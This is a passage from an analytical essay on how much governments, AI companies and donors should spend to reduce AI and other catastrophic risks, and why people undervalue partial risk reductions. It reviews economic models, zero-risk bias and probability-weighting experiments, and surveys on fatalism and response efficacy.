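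A standard result in information security, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to Gordon and Loeb, gives a rough limit on spending. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss without it. If that loss is 60% of a year's GDP, the limit is about 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year for a decade.

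When the model includes the cost of all ten years, large spending is still justified, but only if the risk is higher or people also value future generations. With Jones's other baseline figures unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the recalculated model is about 8% of GDP a year if half of the risk is removable, and zero if only a fifth is. Counting one future generation also makes spending worthwhile at a risk of 1%, though the optimal amount is under 3% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%.

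The published figures don't adequately support the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. That much spending is justified for someone who accepts the researchers' median risk estimate and thinks half of the risk can be removed, but not for a selfish person who puts the risk at 1% and accepts Jones's baseline assumption about how effectively spending reduces it.

### What a government could buy

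A government doesn't need the whole curve to judge a particular programme. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that the United States could fund, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and paying for alignment research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

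1. With a world population below 9 billion, such an event would kill at least five ninths of Americans, on the assumption that everyone is equally exposed. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
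4. Suppose the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The list's benefits exceed its costs by $246 billion, although it would remove only about a twentieth of the risk. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates to put the risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, and the list would lower that by 0.1 percentage points. They count only American lives. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on valuing future generations.

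Their figure for the reduction in risk is a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. A reduction of about 0.06 points would still cover the cost, so their conclusion allows for a fairly large error, but it would not hold if the true reduction were half their minimum.

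The calculation is a weaker guide to AI spending in particular. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and they don't say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk comes from that part. Under the same assumptions, a $10 billion AI programme would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

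Their argument is better for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. This estimate has some basis in experience because pandemics on that scale have happened about once a century, while there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

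Shulman and Thornley's method also suggests a reason for low spending other than a sense of futility. A programme that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their test for the United States alone, because the benefit to Americans would be only $646 billion. It could still be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Each country might correctly calculate that the programme is not in its own interest and turn it down, leaving the world worse off.

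### Paying with computing power

An AI company can do safety work on chips that it would otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models. In Gan's starting scenario, a company puts 50% of its computing power into stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. If nothing changes, the probability of losing control of AI along the way is 75%.

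Gan then lets a regulator reduce the value of the services customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5%. If the company keeps the same split throughout, it can give safety research about 15% of its computing power instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Changing the split over time lowers the probability further, to 51%. The company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway through the development of capabilities. Doing more safety research early helps because the knowledge gained lowers all the danger that comes later, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

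Further cuts to customers' services lower the probability by less. Losing the first 11.5% of services lowers it by 24 percentage points, but doubling the loss from 34.5% to 69.1% lowers it by only 6, from 36% to 30%. By then, it takes less sacrifice to also divert some computing power from the development of stronger models. In Gan's main case, doing both lowers the probability to 21%.

At lower starting risks, the same sacrifice removes fewer points:

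| Probability of catastrophe before | Probability after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

All of these reductions depend on Gan's assumptions. Both the 75% probability and the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut it to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. Gan also assumes that half of the safety learning at the starting split needs no dedicated computing power, and that doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan acknowledges that matching the 40% does not validate these choices.

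The results depend especially on the main scenario's assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the top level. In a case Gan tests where the danger continues, a constant split with the same limit on customers' losses leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. The model is more useful for deciding when to do safety research, and whom to take the computing power from, than for predicting how much risk the research removes. It also takes the size of the sacrifice as given and assigns no value to avoiding catastrophe, so it cannot show whether 11.5% is too much or too little.

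### Danger that makes people impatient

In Jones's model, recommended spending rises with the level of risk. Doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises it from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude instead that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who may not live to enjoy a future benefit have a reason to give it less weight. If only their own survival is in doubt, having children reduces this effect, because the children can enjoy the benefit instead, but extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner show that a family of constant size that cares equally about every generation gives a benefit t years away a weight of (1 − M)^t, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its weight, and at 1%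 a year it keeps about 60%. A family that learns extinction is more likely should therefore care less about anything with distant benefits, including slow work on preventing extinction.

The two models give different results because the danger lasts longer in one than in the other. In Jones's model, the danger comes once and survivors are safe from it afterwards, so a higher risk means there is more risk to remove. In Growiec and Prettner's model, as in Thorstad's simplest one, the danger keeps returning, so a high risk shortens the expected future and makes surviving now worth less. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, compared with about 1,000 at 0.1%.

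Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure would lower the risk can both approve it and become more patient. Even a partial reduction can make them somewhat more patient. Halving a yearly risk of 1%, for example, raises the weight on a benefit 50 years away from about 60% to 78%. But nobody in the model can buy a reduction in risk, so the model gives no estimate of how large or certain a reduction would have to be before people paid for it.

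The theory is also a doubtful explanation of current spending. Growiec and Prettner offer it as one reason humanity invests too little in preventing catastrophes, but they present no evidence on how people behave when they learn of a greater danger. They also observe that political decisions are made as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. But a risk doesn't make people impatient if they ignore it. The effect might keep spending low later, if the public came to believe in the danger but not in any of the remedies.

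### Effectiveness that nobody has measured

The weakest part of Jones's calculation is its assumption about how well mitigation works. In his slides, after deriving what people would pay to avoid the risk, he adds: "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" He assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but he doesn't derive that figure from the results of any safety programme. According to *Future-proofing*, a DT Next newspaper column about the model, he also doesn't suggest how a country might spend so much money.

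Estimates of the cost of reducing risk vary widely. On Jones's baseline curve, lowering every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $10 trillion, or a third of a year's GDP. At the rate Shulman and Thornley assume, the same reduction would cost about $720 billion, a fourteenth as much. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Some of the difference may arise because Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics, for which governments have more familiar remedies.

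To account for this uncertainty, Jones runs the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the table above. Recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. The zeros come from runs where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. When Jones lets the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP and only 12.8% of the runs give zero.

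The simulations show that, within the model, justifying some spending doesn't require a precise figure for effectiveness. They give weaker support for the amount, because every run makes the same mistake of counting only one year's cost for ten years of spending. Counting the cost of all ten years would reduce most of the recommendations in the basic version to zero.

The ranges are also assumptions. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. That leaves only about a 1% chance that the spending would remove less than 1% of it. Someone who suspects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, at any price, would give such low values much more weight and would find more cases in which the best amount to spend is zero.

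The 8.1% average is also not what a government should spend under uncertainty, because each run finds the best budget for someone who knows all the inputs. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and may later find that it could have had the same safety without spending anything, or that its spending bought no safety.

In public, Jones claims less than the average suggests. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly how much should be spent, but that it is far more than is spent now. His slides end with a figure of one third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, which he considers easy to justify.

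We can test that figure without the model. $100 billion is about $300 for each of 330 million Americans. At $10 million per statistical life, the money is well spent if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000.

| Assumed effectiveness | Fall in each American's risk from $100 billion | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline curve | 1 in 87,000 | $0.38 |
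| Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 1 in 7,200 | $4.60 |

Both rows have almost the same residual risk and the same value of life, so whether the $100 billion is a waste or a bargain depends on which estimate of effectiveness is used. A funder who can't narrow the range between the two estimates has better reason to pay for evidence about which safety measures work than to argue over the value of a life.

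A charitable funder faces a harder test than a government, because it can spend its money anywhere in the world. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) is a forum post about Jones's paper, and its title refers to a gap of more than a thousandfold. A commenter on the post objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. The post's author replied that Jones was following the usual practice of governments, which value the lives of their own citizens.

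Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion list of measures would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at a cost of up to $80,000 each, or $16,000 each on their preferred estimate of effectiveness. Both figures are far below the $10 million per death that an American regulator would accept, but well above what health charities spend to prevent a death. If a donor counts all present lives equally and gives no weight to future generations, their money does more good at the charities unless a particular AI safety measure is several times more cost-effective than the list as a whole.

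## Experiments on how people value partial and complete risk reduction

Experimenters have asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or which of several reductions they would choose. Since the 1970s, they have often found that people will pay much more to get rid of a risk than to remove nearly all of it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky linked this finding to the certainty effect, a wider pattern in which an option becomes much less appealing when its good outcome goes from certain to very likely.

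### Insurance that might not pay

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky introduced probabilistic insurance, a cheaper policy that pays a valid claim only with some probability. In their version, a customer whose claim failed got the premium back. People disliked the policy, although Kahneman and Tversky showed that, at a suitably reduced premium, a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility should prefer it to full insurance. (Expected utility works like expected value, except that an extra dollar can matter less to someone who already has a lot of money.)

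Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, tried a more realistic version with no refund. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full insurance. The students then priced a policy that was the same except for a 1% chance that the company wouldn't pay after a fire. The company would draw a two-digit number and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. The median price fell to $500.

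The full policy pays out an average of $625 a year ($125,000 ÷ 200). The 1% gap lowers that by $6.25, but the students wanted $200 off to accept it. They would pay 12% more than the average payout for full cover, but 19% less than the average payout for cover with the gap. So they would pay extra for certainty, and they valued partial protection at less than the losses it would prevent on average.

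Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the discount. Under one standard utility function, someone who would pay $700 for the full policy should pay about $693 for the other. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 such functions, including some with extreme aversion to risk, and the price with the gap never fell below 98.6% of the full price. In their surveys, it was between 69% and 75%:

| Respondents | What they insured | Price of full cover | Price with a 1% chance of no payment |
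|---|---|---|---|
| 86 Stanford students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 |
| 144 university students | Car | $100 | $70 |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 |

The money managers wanted a 25% discount even though they work with financial risk. Later, in 2009, Zimmer and colleagues similarly found that a considerable number of consumers would refuse insurance with any risk of default.

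Wakker and colleagues also asked 57 MBA students at the University of Chicago to price two kinds of incomplete cover for a house. One policy had a 99% chance of paying a claim in full, and the other was certain to pay 99% of any claim. Both reduce the average payout by 1%. The median student would pay 50% of the full price for the first policy and 95% for the second. If people feel the same way about catastrophes, they will prefer a measure that is sure to limit the damage to one that lowers the chance of a disaster. Most work on existential risk from AI aims to lower the chance.

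Nearly all real insurance has gaps, because policies exclude wars and negligence and insurers can go bankrupt. Sellers rarely mention the risk of default, and Wakker and colleagues argue that mentioning it makes a policy much less attractive. An AI developer that publishes an honest estimate of residual risk might have a similar problem if its competitors publish nothing.

### How probability weighting works

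Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, explains the discount by the way people treat probabilities. Instead of multiplying an outcome by its probability, they multiply it by a decision weight. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and flatten the differences between middling ones. Wakker and colleagues illustrate this with a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec, where p is the probability and w(p) its weight:

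w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^0.65)

For the $125,000 house, the calculation has three steps:

1. Without insurance, the chance of an uncovered fire is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Its weight is about 5.2%.
2. With the 1% gap, the chance is 1 in 20,000, but the weight is still about 1.2%.
3. Full insurance lowers both the chance and the weight to zero.

The policy with the gap therefore removes 99% of the risk but only 77% of its weight. A buyer who would pay $700 for full cover should pay about $541 for this policy, which is fairly close to the students' $500.

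Under the same formula, the invented Programme B seems nearly six times as valuable as Programme A, although it prevents half as many deaths. A cuts a 10% risk to 9%, which lowers the risk's weight by 0.9 percentage points, while B eliminates a 0.5% risk, which lowers its weight by 5.2 points. Halving the 0.5% risk would seem worth only 22% as much as eliminating it, whereas Martin and Pindyck's society would pay more than half as much.

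Probability weighting also fits the Russian roulette puzzle that Kahneman and Tversky discussed in 1979. Removing the only bullet lowers the weight on death by 23 percentage points, while removing one of four lowers it by only 12. This matches the common feeling that removing the last bullet is worth more.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because it depends on how people combine the chance of a fire with the chance that the insurer won't pay. The $541 figure is based on the assumption that they multiply the two into a single 1 in 20,000 risk before weighting it. If they instead weight the insurer's 1% chance of not paying separately, that chance gets a weight of about 7%, and the price should fall by only that much. Wakker and colleagues prefer the combined version because it explains the answers better, but they acknowledge that other researchers have favoured the separate version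 in other settings.

### The same protection in different words

How people divide up a problem matters even when the final probabilities are the same. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a test with two groups of college students. One group read about a disease likely to strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that protects half of the people who take it. The other read that the disease had two equally likely strains, each striking 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other.

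In both versions, vaccination cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. Of the students who read about half protection, 40% said they would get vaccinated, compared with 57% of those who read about complete protection against one strain. Kahneman and Tversky call this pseudocertainty, because the protection is complete only if one ignores the other strain. Slovic and colleagues don't give the number of students, so the difference may not be statistically significant. With 50 students in each group, a gap of 17 percentage points would fall just short.

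The effect could help AI safety as well as harm it. A fundraiser could describe the same project as slightly reducing the risk from AI or as eliminating one particular danger. The second description would probably attract more support, but it would often be false.

Mentioning the harm that a measure leaves behind can reverse people's choices. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. When college students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. Other students chose between the same two options, described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain one. Physicians answered in much the same way.

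Both options save 200 lives on average, so neither choice is a mistake by itself, but switching between them because of the wording is. The size of this wording effect is worrying for anyone raising money for a partial measure, because an honest description has to include the people who aren't saved or the risk that remains.

People also turn down partial protection when the danger seems too small to bother with. In the mid-1980s, fewer than one in five American motorists wore a seat belt. Slovic and colleagues point out that a fatal accident happened only about once in 3.5 million trips, so going without a belt could seem reasonable on any one journey. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed was about 1%. Volunteers who considered this lifetime risk responded more favourably to belts, even though the belts were no more effective than before.

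In other laboratory experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people tended to reject insurance against unlikely but very large losses. This is hard to explain with prospect theory, which holds that people exaggerate small probabilities and so should want such insurance. People may exaggerate a small risk when a questionnaire makes them think about it, and otherwise ignore it. If so, a public that rarely thinks about AI catastrophe may neglect partial safety measures simply because it ignores the risk.

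### Household chemicals and hazardous waste

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) measured how more than 1,500 consumers traded money against the risks of using an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. Unlike insurance, which only compensates people after a loss, the measures it studied prevent the harm itself. As the reduction in risk grew, people valued further reductions less, as standard economics predicts. But they would pay extra to eliminate one risk completely.

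Viscusi and colleagues found no strong evidence that consumers would pay a further premium for eliminating several risks at once. Like the vaccine question, this suggests people can be satisfied by completely removing one danger while others remain. The consumers also cared much more about increases in risk than about decreases. A measure that stops a danger from growing may therefore be easier to win support for than one that reduces it by the same amount, but it is often unclear which of these an AI safety measure does.

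Zero-risk bias is easiest to see when the complete fix prevents less harm in total. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, gave people a choice of this kind by post. Two cities have leaking landfills. The larger, with 2 million people, can expect 8 cancer cases a year, and the smaller, with 1 million, can expect 4. Money is limited, so the respondents had to rank three plans:

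| Plan | Cases left in the larger city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean up the smaller city's landfill | 6 (7 for half the respondents) | 0 | 6 (or 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger city's landfill | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Many of the respondents had some influence over policy. Baron and colleagues got answers from 104 legislators or their staff, 94 environmentalists, 89 retired and semi-retired judges, 60 chief executives of oil and chemical companies, 57 economists and 29 experts on hazardous waste policy. Response rates ranged from about 9% for legislators to 45% for judges, so the sample may not represent any of these groups well.

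When complete clean-up prevented only 5 cases, 42% of respondents still ranked it above at least one plan that prevented 6. Baron and colleagues count them all as showing zero-risk bias, but only 11% ranked complete clean-up first. When all three plans prevented 6 cases, 18% ranked complete clean-up first, fewer than the third expected if everyone had ranked the plans at random.

The 42% is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. A large minority didn't rank the plans purely by cases prevented, but most of those people still preferred some other plan to complete clean-up. Some may have answered carelessly, since a person ranking at random would place a given plan above last two-thirds of the time. Others may have wanted to finish a site for practical reasons, such as not having to come back to it. Baron and colleagues call conclusions about bias from a mailed questionnaire tentative.

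Fairness between the cities is a less likely explanation. Each city starts with 4 cases per million people. Completely cleaning up the smaller city's landfill prevents only 5 cases and leaves 3.5 per million in the larger city and none in the smaller. Concentrating on the larger city leaves 1.5 per million there and 3 in the smaller city, which is more equal and also better for the worse-off city. Someone who cared mainly about equal treatment should therefore also have ranked complete clean-up last.

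Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, while economists and waste experts showed it least. Baron and colleagues attributed this to professional training. A foundation with economists on its staff may therefore be less prone to the bias than a legislature, although the money managers' answers about insurance suggest that working with numbers doesn't eliminate it.

### Lives saved out of how many

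People also judge a measure by the share of a problem it solves. This tendency could matter more for AI because it applies even when no complete fix is available. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge programmes that would save lives in camps of different sizes. In two studies, people rated saving a fixed number of lives as significantly more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. By that standard, saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 seems better than saving 1,000 out of 100,000.

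In a third study, people stated the minimum number of lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. They set a much higher minimum when the disease had more potential victims. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this pattern psychophysical numbing and compare it to the way a change in brightness is harder to notice when the light is already strong.

People's answers to the funding question may have been reasonable. Someone might expect a fixed sum to save more people when there are more patients to treat, and so conclude that the money could do more good elsewhere than on a treatment that reaches only a few of them. This doesn't so easily explain the camp studies, where people rated how beneficial a programme was and the number of lives saved was the same.

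People tend to spend more on saving known people than on saving the same number of unknown ones. This tendency, called the identifiable victim effect, may also be due to the proportion of people at risk who can be saved. If a child is trapped in a mine, saving that child saves everyone in danger, but a road safety programme might save ten strangers while thousands of others still die. In two studies, Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the effect and found that the most important was the high proportion of those at risk who could be saved.

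According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, people become less willing to help the same number of victims as the total in need grows, including when the total contains victims whom nobody can help. In 2015, the psychologists Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga used the term pseudoinefficacy for a closely related effect, in which knowing about people who can't be helped can reduce giving to people who can be, as though the help had become less effective.

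The proposed explanation for pseudoinefficacy is that giving feels good, but thinking about the people left behind feels bad and makes giving less rewarding. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* argues that feelings matter in decisions because information without emotion lacks meaning and goes unused. On this view, a donor can know that a gift will save a life and still lose interest.

Pseudoinefficacy is a feeling, whereas perceived futility is a belief. Seeing the expected value might persuade a donor who thinks a safety programme won't be worth the money because catastrophe will probably happen anyway, but it might not move someone who already accepts the calculation and still feels discouraged. The discouraged donor may give more if the appeal doesn't dwell on the risk that remains.

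Findings on pseudoinefficacy may also generalise poorly to extinction risk. In a famine, some people are certain to die despite the donor's help, and the donor can picture them. An AI safety programme leaves a probability of extinction, so either humanity survives or the programme has saved nobody. A donor might find an 8% residual risk less upsetting than eight starving children, or might imagine the catastrophe so vividly that it upsets them more.

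### Telling the explanations apart

Probability weighting, proportion and emotion can all make a partial measure seem less attractive than a complete one, but they don't predict the same choices. Suppose a measure always removes one percentage point of risk. Expected value counts each reduction the same. Prelec's formula and the share of risk removed give very different answers:

| Reduction in risk | Fall in decision weight, in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
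|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 99% | 4.9 | 1% |
| From 60% to 59% | 0.7 | 1.7% |
| From 20% to 19% | 0.7 | 5% |
| From 1% to zero | 6.7 | 100% |

Someone who weights probabilities in this way values a cut in risk from 100% to 99% almost as much as a cut from 1% to zero. People who think doom is certain should therefore be eager to pay for a slight chance of escape, which is the opposite of how they would act if they felt it was futile. Someone who judges by proportion would value the cut from 100% to 99% less than any other one-point cut. If people judge by emotion, there is no fixed prediction, because the value they place on a cut depends on how vividly they imagine the remaining risk.

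None of these explanations fits every experiment. The proportion of risk removed doesn't explain the insurance results, because a policy with a 1% gap still removes 99% of the risk, so people should pay about 99% of the full price for it. Nor does probability weighting explain the camp studies, where people judged a fixed number of lives saved. In the vaccine question, both descriptions give the same final risk and the same share removed, so people must have considered each strain separately. Several habits of judgement probably affect people's answers, and a remedy for one might not work for another.

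They also imply different amounts of damage to AI safety funding. In the middle of the table, a one-point reduction in risk lowers the weight by only about 0.7 points, so a funder with these weights would undervalue it by roughly 30%. A discount of that size is far too small to explain the thousandfold funding gap that some advocates claim. However, the same funder would value removing the last point of some other risk more than nine times as much. Probability weighting is therefore more likely to steer money towards causes that offer a complete fix than to make AI safety look worthless.

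Judging measures by the proportion of the risk they remove could do more harm. A donor who did this strictly would value cutting a risk from 60% to 59% only a sixtieth as much as eliminating a 1% risk, though both prevent the same expected harm. People who believe AI is very dangerous would then value each small improvement least.

### From the laboratory to AI

No published experiment appears to have offered people a choice between partial and complete reductions of AI risk, so applying the existing experiments to AI means extrapolating from other hazards. Those experiments also differ from AI funding in ways that could matter a great deal.

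Most of the choices were hypothetical, and students who said they would pay $500 for insurance might act differently with their own money. Wakker and colleagues reply that hypothetical questions about large sums can be more informative than real bets over small ones. That is a reasonable defense for questions about house fires, but a weaker one for extinction, because nobody has experienced anything similar to guide their answer. Their proof that the discount is irrational also assumes a loss that isn't ruinous, so it doesn't directly apply to extinction.

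The experimenters also gave participants the probabilities. A real funder could be reluctant because they doubt the estimated probabilities, because they dislike the remaining risk, or both, and experiments with known probabilities can't show how much each reason contributes.

Zero-risk bias also applies only when one of the options eliminates a risk. Almost no AI safety projects do that, so the bias can't shift much money from one AI project to another. It could still lead funders to favour a charity that promises to eradicate a disease, or an AI project whose supporters present it as eliminating one danger.

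Most of these studies also date from decades ago, before psychologists commonly registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, a practice that makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The discount on unreliable insurance is the best-supported finding here, because it appeared in several groups and was much larger than any standard theory allows. The waste result is the least secure, because the size of the bias depends heavily on how one counts it.

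Researchers could test this directly for AI by comparing two partial reductions in risk. They could tell one group that a programme would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 60% to 59%, tell another that it would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, and ask both how much the government should pay for it. Expected value and Prelec's formula both predict roughly equal answers. If people judge a reduction by the share of the risk it removes, the second group's answers should be about three times as high.

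## Surveys on whether a sense of futility lowers support for action

Participants in the experiments above had to accept that a partial measure worked as described, but outside the laboratory people decide for themselves whether a safety measure will reduce the danger. Psychologists call the belief that a measure will work "response efficacy" and distinguish it from "self-efficacy", a person's belief that they can carry the measure out. A smoker who doubts that quitting would still do any good has low response efficacy, while one who is sure it would help but doubts their own willpower has low self-efficacy.

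Low response efficacy is easy to confuse with perceived futility. Suppose a government proposes a programme to cut a 10% risk of catastrophe to 9%. A voter who expects the risk to stay at 10% has low response efficacy and, given that belief, is right to oppose the programme, because it would have no expected value. Another voter accepts the 9% figure but calls the programme pointless because the catastrophe could still happen. This voter undervalues a partial reduction. Pseudoinefficacy differs from both, because it can discourage a donor who accepts the figure and values the reduction. Most surveys record only whether people think a measure works, so they can show whether doubt about effectiveness goes with lower support, but rarely whether people who believe in a partial reduction still dismiss it.

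### Believing in a measure and taking it

Most of the evidence on response efficacy comes from research on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings. According to the theory, how strongly people intend to act depends on two judgements. In threat appraisal, they consider how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. In coping appraisal, they consider whether the recommended action works (its response efficacy), whether they can do it and what they would have to give up to do it. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, add that people may respond to a threat with distraction, avoidance or denial, which relieve the fear without reducing the danger. If the theory applies to AI, people who are frightened and see no remedy should be the most likely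 to stop thinking about the subject.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) combined 65 studies with about 30,000 participants, covering more than 20 health issues. The average effect size was 0.52 standard deviations. When two groups differ by that much, about 70% of the higher group score above the lower group's average. The effect size covers the theory as a whole, not response efficacy alone. *Prediction and Intervention in Health-Related Behavior* (Milne, Sheeran and Orbell, 2000) compared threat appraisal with coping appraisal and found that coping appraisal was the better predictor. On this evidence, a campaigner may gain more by persuading people that a remedy works than that the danger is greater than they thought.

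Balla and Hagger describe the correlations between response efficacy and people's intentions and behaviour in these two reviews as medium-sized but highly variable. By the usual convention, a medium-sized correlation is about 0.3, which would account for 9% of the variation between people. They also warn that the reviews looked at only two variables at a time. Someone who believes a vaccine works may also trust their doctor and live near a clinic, and a simple correlation between that belief and vaccination would include the effects of all three.

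Some of the correlation may also arise because people's actions shape their beliefs. Milne and colleagues found that the theory predicted what people were already doing better than what they did later. This would happen if some people took up a habit for other reasons and then came to believe in it.

At least one large cohort is an exception to the general pattern. *The associations between the response efficacy and objective and subjective change* reports no significant association between response efficacy and physical activity, whether measured or self-reported, but a small association with changes in self-reported wholegrain consumption. Exercise may be a hard case, because many people don't exercise even though nearly everyone has heard that it is good for them.

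The pattern is clearer for climate change. Across 106 studies of how people in 23 countries adapt to it, the factors most strongly linked to taking an action were belief that the action works, confidence in one's own ability, negative feelings, and seeing other people act. Knowledge and past experience had relatively weak links with action.

Almost all of this research concerns what people do to protect themselves, such as wearing sunscreen or preparing their homes for a flood. A person worried about AI can't make a model safer themselves and can mostly only vote, donate or support a policy. Each of these helps only if other people also act, and studies of self-protection don't test how people judge the chance that such shared efforts will work.

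### Telling people that a measure works

Experiments are better than surveys at showing cause because researchers randomly choose who hears that a measure works. Many of these experiments use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. Each compared people's intentions, behaviour or both after a fear appeal with those after a weaker appeal, a different kind of message or no message.

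Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals had a stronger effect when they included information that the recommended action works. Reassuring people that they could carry it out made no difference. Bigsby and Albarracín had thought that casting doubt on the action might backfire, but messages that did so were, on average, no less persuasive than messages that left effectiveness out. In one experiment with such a message, researchers told participants that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) analysed 248 samples with about 27,000 people and likewise found no support for the claim that fear appeals backfire if they don't say what would help.

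These results are evidence against the idea that discouraging information destroys support. However, adding good news about effectiveness did help, and an honest description of a partial measure can include less of it, so such measures may gain less support. The experiments also differ in topic and wording as well as in the information they gave about effectiveness, so some of the difference between their results may have other causes.

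The size of the benefit is uncertain too. In an earlier meta-analysis that Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, the correlation between efficacy information in messages and persuasion was only 0.12 to 0.17, well below the usual figure for a medium-sized correlation, perhaps because a few sentences don't change many minds about whether something works. In another meta-analysis, the effect size was 0.38 standard deviations across 8 tests of interventions that had raised only response efficacy, and 0.98 across 7 tests of those that had also raised self-efficacy. The gap suggests that believing in a remedy has more effect when people also think they can use it, though 7 or 8 tests are too few to be confident of the exact figures.

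A frightening message can also lower support without making anyone feel that action is futile. *Apocalypse Soon?* describes two experiments on messages about the dire consequences of global warming, and proposes that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. On this account, people protect that belief by denying or discounting global warming, which makes them less willing to act against it. A pollster who saw only the drop in willingness could mistake it for despair. The remedies would differ, because evidence that a policy works would do little to persuade someone who doesn't believe there is a problem.

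### When people think climate change is unstoppable

The largest study of fatalism and willingness to pay, Mayer and Smith's *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), analysed two cross-national surveys representing more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to change their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it. People who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. The link between seeing the danger and being willing to act also depended on this belief, so fatalism may hold back people who are already worried.

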